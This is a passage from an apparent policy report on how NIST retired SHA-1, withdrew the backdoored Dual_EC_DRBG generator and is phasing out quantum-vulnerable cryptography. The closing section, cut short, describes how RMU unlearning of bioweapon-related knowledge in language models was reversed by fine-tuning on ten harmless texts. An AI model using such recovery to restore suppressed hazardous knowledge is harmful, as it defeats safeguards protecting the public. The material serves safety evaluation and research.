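The 2017 collision did little harm to federal signatures because NIST had disallowed new SHA-1 signatures more than three years earlier. NIST's policy page has no entry for 2017. But Barker and Roginsky's March 2019 revision still permitted SHA-1 signatures wherever NIST's guidance on a particular protocol specifically allowed them, two years after a colliding pair of files became available to download.

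The 2017 method was of limited use to forgers because both files had to start with the same data. In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed this limit in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They reported a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different beginnings, such as two people's names, and adds computed data to each until the hashes match. A forger needs this kind of collision to fake a certificate of identity. The attack took two months on 900 graphics cards and cost about $75,000. They estimated that someone could repeat it on cheap rented cards for $45,000, and find an ordinary collision for $11,000.

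NIST cited their paper when it decided in December 2022 to end the remaining uses of SHA-1. It wrote that attacks on SHA-1 "as used in other applications" had become increasingly severe. It named no attack that broke HMAC or key derivation with SHA-1, so it was retiring SHA-1 for those uses before a break. The theoretical attack of 2005 had been enough for NIST to start retiring SHA-1 for signatures. For everything else, NIST waited until attacks were practical and cheap, and then allowed another eight years.

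| Period | Making new signatures | Verifying old signatures | HMAC, key derivation and random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2006 | Stop as soon as practical; SHA-2 required after 2010 | Missing from the uses permitted after 2010 | Allowed |
| 2011 to 2013 | Deprecated | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2014 to 2030 | Disallowed, with exceptions for some protocols | Legacy use | Acceptable; deprecated under the 2024 draft |
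| After 2030 | Disallowed | Legacy use | Disallowed for new data; legacy use for data already protected |

In the October 2024 draft, Barker and Roginsky drop the exception for protocols. They also explain that the legacy use of signatures needs more care than the legacy use of encryption, because someone could make a SHA-1 signature after the ban and backdate it, and the signature alone doesn't show when it was made. They advise that in most cases software should not trust such a signature without displaying a warning, and that it can reduce the risk further by treating the signature as invalid. They allow an exception if other evidence, such as a well-protected log file, shows that nobody has altered the signature since before the status changed.

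### Enforcement through purchasing

NIST relies on the validation programme for cryptographic modules, and on the purchasing rules that refer to it, rather than on inspectors who search federal computers for SHA-1. After 31 December 2030, NIST will move every validated module that has SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to the programme's historical list. The programme defines this as a status for modules that agencies "should not include" in new procurements, according to *FIPS 140-3*, a guide to the standard by the security company Keyfactor. NIST's Chris Celi put it more strongly in the agency's press release, saying that after 2030 the federal government will not be permitted to buy modules that still use SHA-1.

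In 2030, a module that still lists SHA-1 as approved will lose its active status, even if it also contains good hash functions. This is harsher than the retirement of DES, when products that also offered AES kept their validation. NIST has milder options, because in its table of algorithm transitions it can set one date after which suppliers may no longer submit modules with an algorithm, and another on which existing modules become historical. For generating signatures with DSA, an older signature algorithm, NIST set only the first date, in February 2024, and did not change the status of modules already validated.

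The deadline affects suppliers well before 2030. A validation lasts five years, but a module with SHA-1 validated in 2028 would lose its active status after two or three years. To avoid this, the encryption supplier wolfSSL announced in *FIPS 140-3 and SHA-1 Retirement* that it would leave SHA-1 out of every module it submitted from 31 December 2025, five years before the deadline. It also advised customers to replace SHA-1 in HMACs and key derivation, where NIST still accepts it.

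The historical list is less binding on systems already in service. NIST (2019) scheduled all remaining certificates under the older module standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to the list on 22 September 2026. FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal agencies, told suppliers still waiting for validation under the new standard, FIPS 140-3, that they could keep using a historical module if they tracked it as a risk. In July 2026 more than 500 modules were in laboratory testing or under review. Celi had warned in 2022 that backlogs often build up before a deadline, and recommended submitting modules without SHA-1 well in advance. If an agency's supplier is waiting in a similar queue in 2030, the agency may have to choose between an old module and one whose review isn't finished.

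NIST has been slow with its own part of the work. It announced that before 2031 it would publish a new hash standard, FIPS 180-5, without SHA-1, revise SP 800-131A, and produce a transition strategy for the validation programmes. The review of FIPS 180-4 opened in June 2022, NIST proposed the revision in December, and nobody commented on the proposal. In *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023), published the following March, NIST said that work on the new text had not yet begun.

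No draft of FIPS 180-5 seems to have appeared by late 2026. In March 2026, the page for the current text, NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), showed only the three-year-old note about the decision to revise it, and NIST's press release, updated in April, still listed FIPS 180-5 as a plan. The revision of SP 800-131A is also still a draft, so the 2019 exception for protocols remains in force. Suppliers still know the end date because NIST published it separately. When FIPS 180-5 appears, the SHA-1 specification will stay available in the archived copy of FIPS 180-4 so that people can still process old data, according to NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2022).

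### How the browser makers did it

Websites prove their identity with certificates, statements signed by companies called certificate authorities. For years most of these signatures used SHA-1. NIST's rules did not apply to certificate authorities, and many kept issuing SHA-1 certificates after federal agencies had to stop making SHA-1 signatures.

Browser makers ended the use of SHA-1 certificates. Microsoft announced a timetable in November 2013, and Google followed in September 2014 with a plan for Chrome to show increasingly severe warnings. The industry's common rules prohibited new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. SecurityWeek gives the date as 1 January 2017, which is closer to when browsers began rejecting existing ones. Chrome stopped accepting them in January 2017, Firefox finished phasing them out on 24 February, the day after the first collision became public, and Microsoft's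 browsers followed in May.

Browser makers took three and a half years to remove SHA-1, from Microsoft's announcement to the last major browser. NIST took almost eight years to go from its 2006 instruction to its ban on new signatures. But the browser makers started so late that they finished more than three years after NIST.

The browser makers also had an easier task. A few companies could use automatic updates to change what most of the world's browsers accepted. A site that kept its old certificate lost visitors at once, while a federal agency with an old module might not notice anything until its next purchase. A website owner can replace a certificate in a day, and certificates expire within a few years anyway, so the browser makers could refuse to verify SHA-1 signatures at all. NIST had to keep verification as a legacy use because an official who has since retired can't re-sign a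 2004 contract.

### Whether 25 years was too long

The case that NIST was too slow is strongest for signatures. A successor had been available since 2002, so NIST lacked the excuse it had for much of the life of DES. It set a deadline almost five years ahead, allowed three more years after that deadline had passed, and then left exceptions that outlasted the first public collision. NIST could not have known whether an intelligence agency was already producing collisions in secret, so the lack of a published collision until 2017 doesn't prove that SHA-1 signatures were safe between 2010 and 2013.

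By contrast, nobody had broken SHA-1 as used in HMAC and key derivation, so banning these uses in 2010 would have forced agencies to replace working equipment for little or no gain in security. Even after the 2022 announcement, Cybersecurity Dive called the issue "only moderately urgent". The long phase-out also let suppliers drop SHA-1 as they renewed their validations. The phase-out again ends as general strength requirements rise, since the 2024 draft requires hash functions to provide 128 bits of collision resistance from 1 January 2031.

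NIST estimates that past cryptographic transitions have taken 10 to 20 years from standardisation to full integration, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, which describes the agency's October 2026 report. The ban on new SHA-1 signatures came a little over eleven years after SHA-2 was published in 2002, near the short end of that range, but complete retirement will take 28 years, well beyond it. That total is a poor measure of how long agencies were exposed to a known attack, because for seventeen of those years the approved uses were mostly ones that a collision doesn't break.

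Retiring SHA-1 one use at a time left it in approved products, where developers could call it for the wrong purpose. Deciding which purposes are wrong takes some knowledge of cryptography, so a complete ban is easier to follow and to check. NIST could have combined the two approaches in 2006 by barring SHA-1 from all new products while letting existing HMAC systems keep running. It encouraged designers to keep SHA-1 out of new products but did not require them to.

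## Dual_EC_DRBG, withdrawn in an emergency

In September 2013, NIST told users to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Five days earlier, the New York Times had reported, from leaked documents, on the NSA's efforts to defeat encryption. NIST had approved the algorithm in 2006 and kept it after two Microsoft researchers warned in 2007 that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output. The withdrawal was much more abrupt than that of SHA-1, which NIST gave users more than two decades to replace.

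Much of the public information about the case comes from *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's outside advisers on the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. The report includes minutes of a long briefing by NIST staff and separate assessments by the experts who heard it.

### How its designer could predict the output

Software that makes encryption keys needs random numbers so that nobody can guess the keys. A computer can collect some randomness from events such as the timing of keystrokes, but not much. A deterministic random bit generator, or DRBG, turns a short random seed into a long string that looks random, as Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues explain in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, and calculates each output and the next state from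 it. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the later output, including any keys made from it, and can then decrypt what those keys protect, however strong the cipher is.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the original point and the result is infeasible. The standard specified two points, $P$ and $Q$. Kelsey, then a NIST cryptographer, described the generator's steps in a December 2013 talk, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*. If the state is $s$, the generator calculates the point $sQ$, takes its horizontal coordinate as an integer, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest. It then calculates $sP$, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the new state.

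Suppose someone knows a number $e$ such that $P = eQ$. They see one output and try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, which gives them a list of candidates for $sQ$. Then they multiply each candidate by $e$. For the right one,

$$e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP$$

and the coordinate of $sP$ is the generator's next state. Later output shows which candidate was right. According to Project Bullrun's *The basic back door*, on a website about the generator, 32 bytes of output are enough. An eavesdropper might get them from nonces, one-time values that many protocols send unencrypted.

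The number $e$ always exists, so the danger depends on whether anyone knows it. A designer can pick $e$ first and calculate one point from the other, and the published points will still look random. To rule this out, a designer can derive the points from a public seed by a fixed procedure, so that nobody knows $e$.

### Warnings from 2004 to 2007

Dual_EC_DRBG reached NIST through X9, a committee that writes standards for the American financial industry. X9 began work on random number generation in 1998 and added NSA's generator to its draft in 2003. NIST started its own version, SP 800-90, in 2005 and published it in 2006 with four generators, two of them from NSA. According to Kelsey, federal employees at the two agencies did most of the work on both documents.

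On 27 October 2004, NIST staff asked a company called Cygnacom who had generated $P$ and $Q$, according to Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer and one of the outside experts. Cygnacom replied that NSA had told it not to talk about the matter. By 2005 members of X9 knew that the points could conceal a trapdoor, a secret way to defeat the generator. A patent application by Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, with a priority date of 21 January 2005, described how to choose points that ruled out a trapdoor.

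Kelsey later wrote that the obvious response would have been to generate new points verifiably at random and put them in the standard. But at least one vendor had already used NSA's original points, so X9 and NIST kept those and added an optional procedure for generating others. As far as NIST knew, nobody ever used the procedure. NIST had given vendors little reason to use it, because it recommended the original points as a way to avoid potentially weak ones and required products to include them to pass validation.

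In 2006 researchers found another fault, a slight statistical bias in the output. NIST could have reduced it by dropping more bits, but NSA said this was unnecessary and NIST agreed. The same change would have made the trapdoor impractical, because every extra bit dropped doubles the number of candidates an attacker must try. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton and another of the experts, suggests this might be why NSA opposed the change.

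NIST then modified the generator in March 2007. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that letting users mix additional input into the generator had accidentally broken the trapdoor, and that NSA persuaded NIST to restore it. The theory fits the order of events, but Project Bullrun had no public statement from NIST to confirm it.

The warning became widely known in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented the attack at the Crypto conference. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they objected that NIST had not stated how $Q$ was derived. On 15 November, Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. He noted that it was too slow for anyone to choose willingly, and that replacing one random number generator with another is easy. NIST replied in a letter that it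 had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers, and therefore "no plans to withdraw the algorithm at this time".

### Why NIST kept it

NIST was waiting for evidence that a trapdoor existed, which outsiders could hardly supply. Shumow and Ferguson could show that one was possible, but only someone who had $e$, or had seen NSA's records, could show that it was there. At the briefing in May 2014, NIST staff admitted that they had asked themselves, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?", when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

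NIST could have got better evidence by asking NSA to demonstrate how it had chosen the points. According to Steven Lipner, a Microsoft security manager on the panel, NSA told NIST that it had generated them in a secure, classified way. This may have been true, but nobody outside NSA could check it. Felten proposes that NIST could instead have generated new points itself in a public ceremony. NIST would not have had to accuse NSA of anything or establish what NSA knew.

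NIST also lacked the expertise to argue with NSA, because nobody on its staff specialised in elliptic curves at the time. Its cryptographers spent most of their limited time on the generators they knew best. They considered a trapdoor unlikely and knew that the Department of Defense was already using the algorithm as NSA had specified it.

NSA argued that keeping its points would protect existing investment. Preneel calls this argument very weak, because two computers can communicate without using the same random number generator. NIST could have allowed other points without breaking existing products or invalidating their certification. Felten says that some companies had implemented X9's version while it was still a draft, and that their products then became an argument against changing it. Any technique mandate carries the risk that a sponsor will get its method into use early and later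 cite that use as a reason to keep it.

### Advice in five days, formal removal in 21 months

NIST's slides for the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, list a New York Times article of 5 September 2013 among the reports that caused concern. The leaked documents described an NSA programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influence standards. On 10 September NIST (2013) strongly recommended against using Dual_EC_DRBG until the agency had resolved the concerns. It also reissued the whole publication, by then called SP 800-90A, as a draft open for comment until 6 November. According to an update in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), on 19 September the security company RSA told developers to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, the default generator in its BSAFE software.

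No new attack prompted the advice. The mathematics was the same as in 2007, but NIST now had reason to doubt its source.

In December Kelsey still listed a phase-out period among NIST's plans, but on 21 April 2014 NIST removed the generator from the draft and did not intend to allow any transition period after the final text appeared. NIST (2014) cited its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence in the algorithm as its reasons. It acknowledged that new points might have solved the technical problem but decided not to try them. It told vendors not to wait for the final text before switching to another generator, and advised agencies to ask their suppliers whether products relied on Dual_EC_DRBG.

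Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) noted that even this step came more than six months after the September reports. NIST took two more rounds of comments, ending on 23 May and 31 December, and announced the final revision in June 2015 in *NIST revises key computer security publication on random number generation* (2015). Dual_EC_DRBG therefore remained formally approved for 21 months after NIST told people not to use it. NIST retired the generator without deciding whether the trapdoor existed, and its August bulletin (NIST, 2015) still mentioned only concerns that the algorithm might contain a weakness.

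The formal delay probably mattered little, because many vendors had rushed to remove or disable the generator by December 2013. They could do so quickly because SP 800-90A contained three alternatives. More than 50 validated modules included Dual_EC_DRBG, but most also had another generator, and in some cases users only had to change a setting. NIST could not have withdrawn DES so abruptly in 1987, when most agencies had nothing suitable to replace it. Even after the switch from Dual_EC_DRBG, anyone who knew $e$ could still attack traffic they had recorded earlier.

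### What the advisers found

NIST began reviewing its procedures in November 2013 and, in February 2014, asked the Visiting Committee to examine them. The committee recruited seven experts from industry, universities and standards bodies, and adopted its report on 14 July 2014. It found procedural weaknesses in how NIST came to include Dual_EC_DRBG. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, become able to reject NSA's advice, and seek changes to the consultation requirement wherever it hindered independent decisions.

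The experts disagreed about what had happened. Felten thought it highly likely that NSA had created a trapdoor, but believed NIST had acted in good faith. Lipner saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm. Preneel called NIST negligent and said he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit. *Dual EC* (2015), a history of the standard by outside researchers, is harsher, describing NSA as controlling NIST during the process.

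Better records might have narrowed these differences. Lipner found that NIST had handled objections informally and could not fully document what it had decided or why. NSA sent nobody to the May meeting, and NIST could not give the panel its correspondence with NSA until NSA had reviewed it. Preneel had seen no internal documents on the standard when he wrote his assessment.

### NIST IR 7977

NIST (2016) published its revised procedures in March 2016 as internal report IR 7977, after drafts in February 2014 and January 2015. Several of the report's commitments correspond closely to the failures in this case.

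| Failure with Dual_EC_DRBG | Commitment in IR 7977 |
|---|---|
| Nobody explained where $P$ and $Q$ came from | NIST will explain the design of new algorithms, including the origin of any constants |
| NIST listed NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements | NIST will name authors, and will name an agency as designer even if it cannot name the individuals |
| NIST did not track objections properly | NIST will publish and answer every comment on a draft, within the law, and give reasons for substantive changes |
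| NIST copied material from a committee whose drafts the public could not read | NIST will consider how open a committee's process was before adopting its standard |
| NIST relied on NSA's knowledge of elliptic curves | NIST will maintain its own expertise and make independent decisions |

IR 7977 leaves NSA with a large role. The law still requires NIST to consult NSA, and technical staff from the two agencies meet every month. NIST promises to consider and acknowledge NSA's comments whenever they arrive, but it may have to withhold national security information. If that information affects a standard, NIST promises to make every effort to publish a meaningful summary. Outside cryptographers may then have to judge a decision without seeing all the evidence for it.

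IR 7977 allows immediate withdrawal in an emergency but doesn't specify what evidence would justify it, who would assess that evidence or how soon. Preneel had recommended an emergency procedure with extra resources to monitor new research and assess its impact. Without a defined trigger, NIST could again answer a warning like the one in 2007 by saying it had no evidence of a secret.

In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) doubted that procedural changes would be enough to prevent a repeat. He considered it more important to have independent expertise, a different relationship with NSA, and staff who recognised that well-funded attackers might target the standards process. NIST promised to review IR 7977 every five years, but the NIST page on its development, updated in August 2025, lists no edition after the first.

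### When the sponsor has an interest in the technique

NSA protects American information, which gives it a reason to strengthen standards, but it also intercepts other people's, which gives it a reason to weaken them in ways only it can exploit. Its work on DES fits both motives. It strengthened the cipher's internal tables, but Felten notes that it also pressed to cut the key from 64 bits to 56, a change for which he knows of no technical justification.

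NIST kept NSA's other generator, Hash_DRBG, which NIST staff had modified extensively, so a ban on NSA contributions would have excluded good work along with the bad. A more workable rule is to require the sponsor to explain its design and let someone else decide whether the technique stays. An AI developer would need the same separation if a rule mandated its own safeguard.

It is harder to decide what to do if the sponsor won't explain. *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* quotes a strict recommendation from the advisers' reports that NIST should presume any standard with significant NSA input is "tainted" and schedule it for early replacement, unless it has a security proof that cryptographers accept. This puts the burden of proof on the sponsor, the only party that knows what it did, but it could also force users to replace sound algorithms.

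The elliptic curves in NIST's digital signature standard were an obvious candidate. NSA had supplied their seeds without explaining how it chose them. Felten calculated that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to NSA, the agency could have found a seed for one after about a million tries. He had no evidence that it had done so. He recommended generating new curves in public but still allowing the old ones so that existing products would keep working. In 2015 Kelsey said that NIST was re-examining its elliptic-curve methods but knew of no significant attack on the curves.

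NIST had better reason to keep the curves than to keep Dual_EC_DRBG. NSA would have needed a mathematical discovery unknown to everyone else to exploit the curves. But anyone able to choose $P$ and $Q$ could have built a trapdoor into the generator using published mathematics. The curves would also have been harder to replace than the generator, because people who exchange signatures have to use compatible methods.

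## Public-key cryptography retired before quantum computers can break it

NIST plans to stop approving RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2035, although nobody has publicly broken either at the key lengths NIST recommends. These methods protect web connections, software updates and digital signatures worldwide. A large enough quantum computer would break both, and NIST is retiring them because it forecasts that someone will build one, whereas it waited for a public demonstration that DES could be broken before retiring it.

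### What a quantum computer would break

DES and AES are symmetric ciphers, in which the sender and the receiver share one secret key. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one that the owner publishes and one that stays private. It lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open network (key establishment) and then encrypt their messages with AES. The owner can also sign a document with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

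All this depends on nobody being able to work out the private key from the public one. An RSA public key contains a number $N$, the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Elliptic-curve methods rely on the difficulty of finding the number by which someone has multiplied a point, the same problem that lies behind the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG. Ordinary computers cannot solve either problem in practice at the sizes in use.

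In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve both. To factorise $N$, choose a number $a$ that shares no factor with it and look at the remainders that $a, a^2, a^3, \ldots$ leave on division by $N$. They repeat with some period $r$, and $a^r$ leaves the remainder 1. If $r$ is even, then $N$ divides

$$a^r - 1 = (a^{r/2} - 1)(a^{r/2} + 1)$$

and usually each bracket shares a different factor with $N$, which an ordinary computer can extract at once. For $N = 15$ and $a = 7$ the remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1, so $r = 4$. The brackets are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15.

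The hard step is finding the period when $N$ has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer could work on a vast number of exponents in combination and make most of the wrong answers cancel out, so that a measurement reveals the period. A similar calculation solves the elliptic-curve problem. Longer keys are a poor defence, because the quantum computer's work grows fairly slowly with key length.

Quantum computers threaten symmetric ciphers and hash functions much less. In their November 2024 draft of IR 8547, NIST's report on the transition, Moody and colleagues expected no need to move away from these standards, except for a few at the 112-bit security level that NIST was already retiring.

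No known computer can run Shor's algorithm on real keys. Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), acknowledged this in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum to federal agencies, but added that steady progress might produce such a computer in the coming decade. The method of attack has been public for more than thirty years, so the uncertainty is about engineering. Hellman's 1975 warning about DES also concerned a known attack whose feasibility depended on engineering.

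### Harvest now, decrypt later

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption, which cryptographers call "harvest now, decrypt later". The data's owner can't protect the recorded copy afterwards, just as a developer can't recall published model weights, so the owner has to change algorithms before such a computer exists.

Moody and colleagues express the timing with a rule known as Mosca's theorem. Let $X$ be the number of years the data must stay secret, $Y$ the number of years the move to new algorithms will take, and $Z$ the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. Data is at risk if

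$$X + Y > Z$$

because someone could record a message on the last day of the transition, and that message must still stay secret for $X$ years. Suppose an agency started in 2026 with data that has to stay secret for ten years. If it finished at the end of 2035, it would be safe only if no capable machine existed before the end of 2045. Finishing at the end of 2030 would bring that date forward to 2040. NIST's reviews of DES had left out $X$.

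Signatures are less urgent, because a quantum computer built in 2040 can't change the result of an identity check that a bank makes today. Moody and colleagues therefore allow authentication systems to keep the old algorithms until a quantum computer can break them. Owners must then switch those algorithms off. They make an exception for devices whose signature-checking code nobody can update after manufacture. If such a device might still be in use by then, its maker must build in quantum-resistant signatures from the start.

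### The 2030, 2031 and 2035 dates

Under the final IR 8547, published on 27 October 2026, NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (NIST, 2026). The later date comes from National Security Memorandum 10, which the president issued in May 2022 with the goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by then.

NIST had planned to disallow public-key algorithms with 112 bits of security, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, from 1 January 2031. In the 2024 draft it proposed only to deprecate them from that date, so that organisations could keep using them while moving to post-quantum algorithms. A ban in 2031 could have pushed some organisations into changing twice, first to longer RSA keys and then to the new algorithms.

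The draft proposed deprecation only at the 112-bit level, but the final version seems to extend it to stronger keys. Two accounts of the final version, Cybersecurity360's *Crittografia post-quantistica, il NIST fissa le scadenze per la migrazione* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), list EdDSA among the algorithms to be deprecated after 2030. NIST approves EdDSA, a signature algorithm, only at strengths of about 128 bits and above. If these accounts are right, users of longer keys will also have to assess and accept a risk from 2031.

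The other change is that the most sensitive systems now have fixed, earlier deadlines. In the draft, Moody and colleagues wrote only that some systems might need to move sooner and that later guidance could specify which. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, on 22 June 2026, and Vought issued his memorandum two days later. According to The Vanguard USA, NIST explains in the final report that the period from 2030 to 2035 is for lower-risk systems with legacy constraints and doesn't postpone the earlier deadlines.

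| Systems | What has to happen, and when |
|---|---|
| National security systems | New commercial systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027; older systems that can't run them go by 2030 |
| High-value assets, high-impact systems and others with highly sensitive data | Post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031 |
| Other federal systems | Old algorithms deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 |

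ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* summarises the separate policy that sets the dates in the first row. The high-impact systems in the second row are those for which the government rates the potential harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as high. Vought also tells agencies to consider whether data will still be sensitive in 2030, so $X$ affects the decision. Key establishment comes a year before signatures because it protects the traffic that eavesdroppers can store.

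The order also instructs the council that writes federal purchasing rules to propose that covered contractors comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations finish initial planning by 2028, move high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the transition by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track*.

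### Whether the dates are too late

Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "too late. Way too late" in FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. She thinks a capable quantum computer could arrive before then, and that the plan would probably leave most federal systems exposed. She also notes that the sooner one arrives, the more of the harvested data will still be useful.

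Phil Stupak, a former official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, doubts that agencies can move faster. They need products that don't all exist yet and money that Congress has to provide. He adds that the first machine able to break today's encryption may do so slowly, in which case the practical threat could come years later.

Earlier transitions support Stupak's view of what agencies can manage. NIST published the new standards in August 2024, so the 2030 deadline allows six years and four months, while past transitions took 10 to 20 years. Even 2035 is near the short end of that range. But this doesn't answer Dunkin, because the time agencies need doesn't affect when a quantum computer will appear. If she is right about the forecast, agencies should choose which data to protect first and stop sending some data over networks they can't upgrade in time.

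The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found them poorly prepared for the transition. Its report, made public on 6 October 2026, examined whether 24 major agencies had inventoried their vulnerable cryptography, assessed the transition's funding needs, and tested the new algorithms in their own systems. None had fully done all three, according to MeriTalk. GAO blamed shortages of expertise, inadequate processes for inventories and funding, and missing plans for testing. The public report is based on the same audit as a restricted September 2025 report, so it describes agencies before the executive order and can't show whether the order has helped.

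Vought gave agencies 120 days, until 22 October, to submit migration plans that aligned with IR 8547. NIST published the final version of IR 8547 five days after that deadline, so agencies had only the 2024 draft to work from. They can revise their plans, which Vought says should mature over time.

### Successors from an open competition

Retiring an algorithm early is useful only if its successor is sound. In 2016, NIST opened a competition for post-quantum algorithms, similar to the one for AES. According to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026), the competition started with 82 algorithms from groups in 25 countries. After several rounds of elimination, NIST published three standards on 13 August 2024: ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

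One candidate, SIKE, shows why the rounds took so long. It was a key-establishment method designed to resist quantum computers, based on maps between elliptic curves, and it attracted interest for its small keys. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that ran on a conventional computer and recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not approved SIKE, so it had no standard to withdraw and no products to remove from its lists.

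The same thing happened this year to HAWK, a signature algorithm. NIST is running a further competition for signatures because most of its first choices rely on structured lattices (Smith, 2026, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*). A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a structured lattice has extra algebraic regularity that makes the algorithms efficient. HAWK was one of nine candidates to reach the third round in May 2026. In July, the AI company Anthropic disclosed an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, and NIST dropped the algorithm, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*.

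Doubts can also arise after approval. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still calls the two algorithms among the strongest available, but says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices (The Block, *'A complete nothingburger'*, 2026).

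The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, checked the work. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports the group's finding that, at the sizes in NIST's standards, the new attack needs far more computing power than the best existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. The group advised agencies to continue their post-quantum migration, because delay would prolong their reliance on RSA and elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group also expects researchers to improve the attack soon. The group asked NIST to prioritize standards based on more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

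The request is most pressing for key establishment. Agencies that lost confidence in ML-DSA could use SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions, though its signatures are larger and signing is slower. ML-KEM has no such alternative yet. NIST chose a backup called HQC in March 2025, but its list of publications, *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017, updated August 2026), contains no HQC standard, even in draft.

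### Systems that can change algorithms

NIST also wants organisations to make the next replacement easier, since the new algorithms may fail too. In its announcement of the white paper *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (CSWP 39), NIST defines cryptographic agility as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and networks without losing security or interrupting operations. NIST updated the paper in June 2026.

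Vought describes what this involves in practice. Developers should keep the choice of algorithm in a configuration file, so that an administrator can change it without waiting for a new software release. Programs should get their cryptography from libraries that accept new algorithms as plug-ins, and the systems that store keys have to handle the new types of key. Two computers should be able to negotiate an algorithm that both support. But an attacker who interferes with the negotiation may make both computers fall back on an old algorithm, so administrators need to be able to switch retired algorithms off completely.

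Organisations can also hedge by using an old and a new algorithm together. In a hybrid key establishment, the two computers agree on one secret $Z$ with an elliptic-curve method and another, $T$, with ML-KEM. They join the two and derive the working key from the result:

$$K = \mathrm{KDF}(Z \,\|\, T)$$

Here KDF is a key derivation function. If the designers combine the secrets properly, an attacker has to break both methods to find $K$. This protects against another unexpected break like SIKE's. The review group recommends combining algorithms that rest on different mathematics. Moody and colleagues allow hybrids but expect them to be temporary, because the added complexity brings costs and risks, and users have to transition again when they drop the old algorithm.

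Switching algorithms is hardest in hardware. On 2 December 2026, NSA urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms faster. It warned that the algorithms that check a device's firmware, its built-in software, may be difficult to update during the device's working life, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). An agency that buys a device without quantum-resistant protection may later have to replace the hardware. For these purchases, the effective deadline is the day the agency signs the contract, even if NIST allows the old algorithm until 2035.

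## Unlearning methods found to suppress knowledge

The invented Method X closely resembles a real method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), introduced in March 2024. Researchers soon regarded RMU as the leading unlearning method. It cut a language model's score on questions related to biological weapons almost to the level of guessing. By September, another group had restored nearly all of the lost score by fine-tuning the model on ten harmless texts.

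### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method together with a test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test's first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to write. Questions about the most dangerous facts would have helped attackers, so the experts who wrote the test asked about related facts, such as precursors and components. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker needs, but a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

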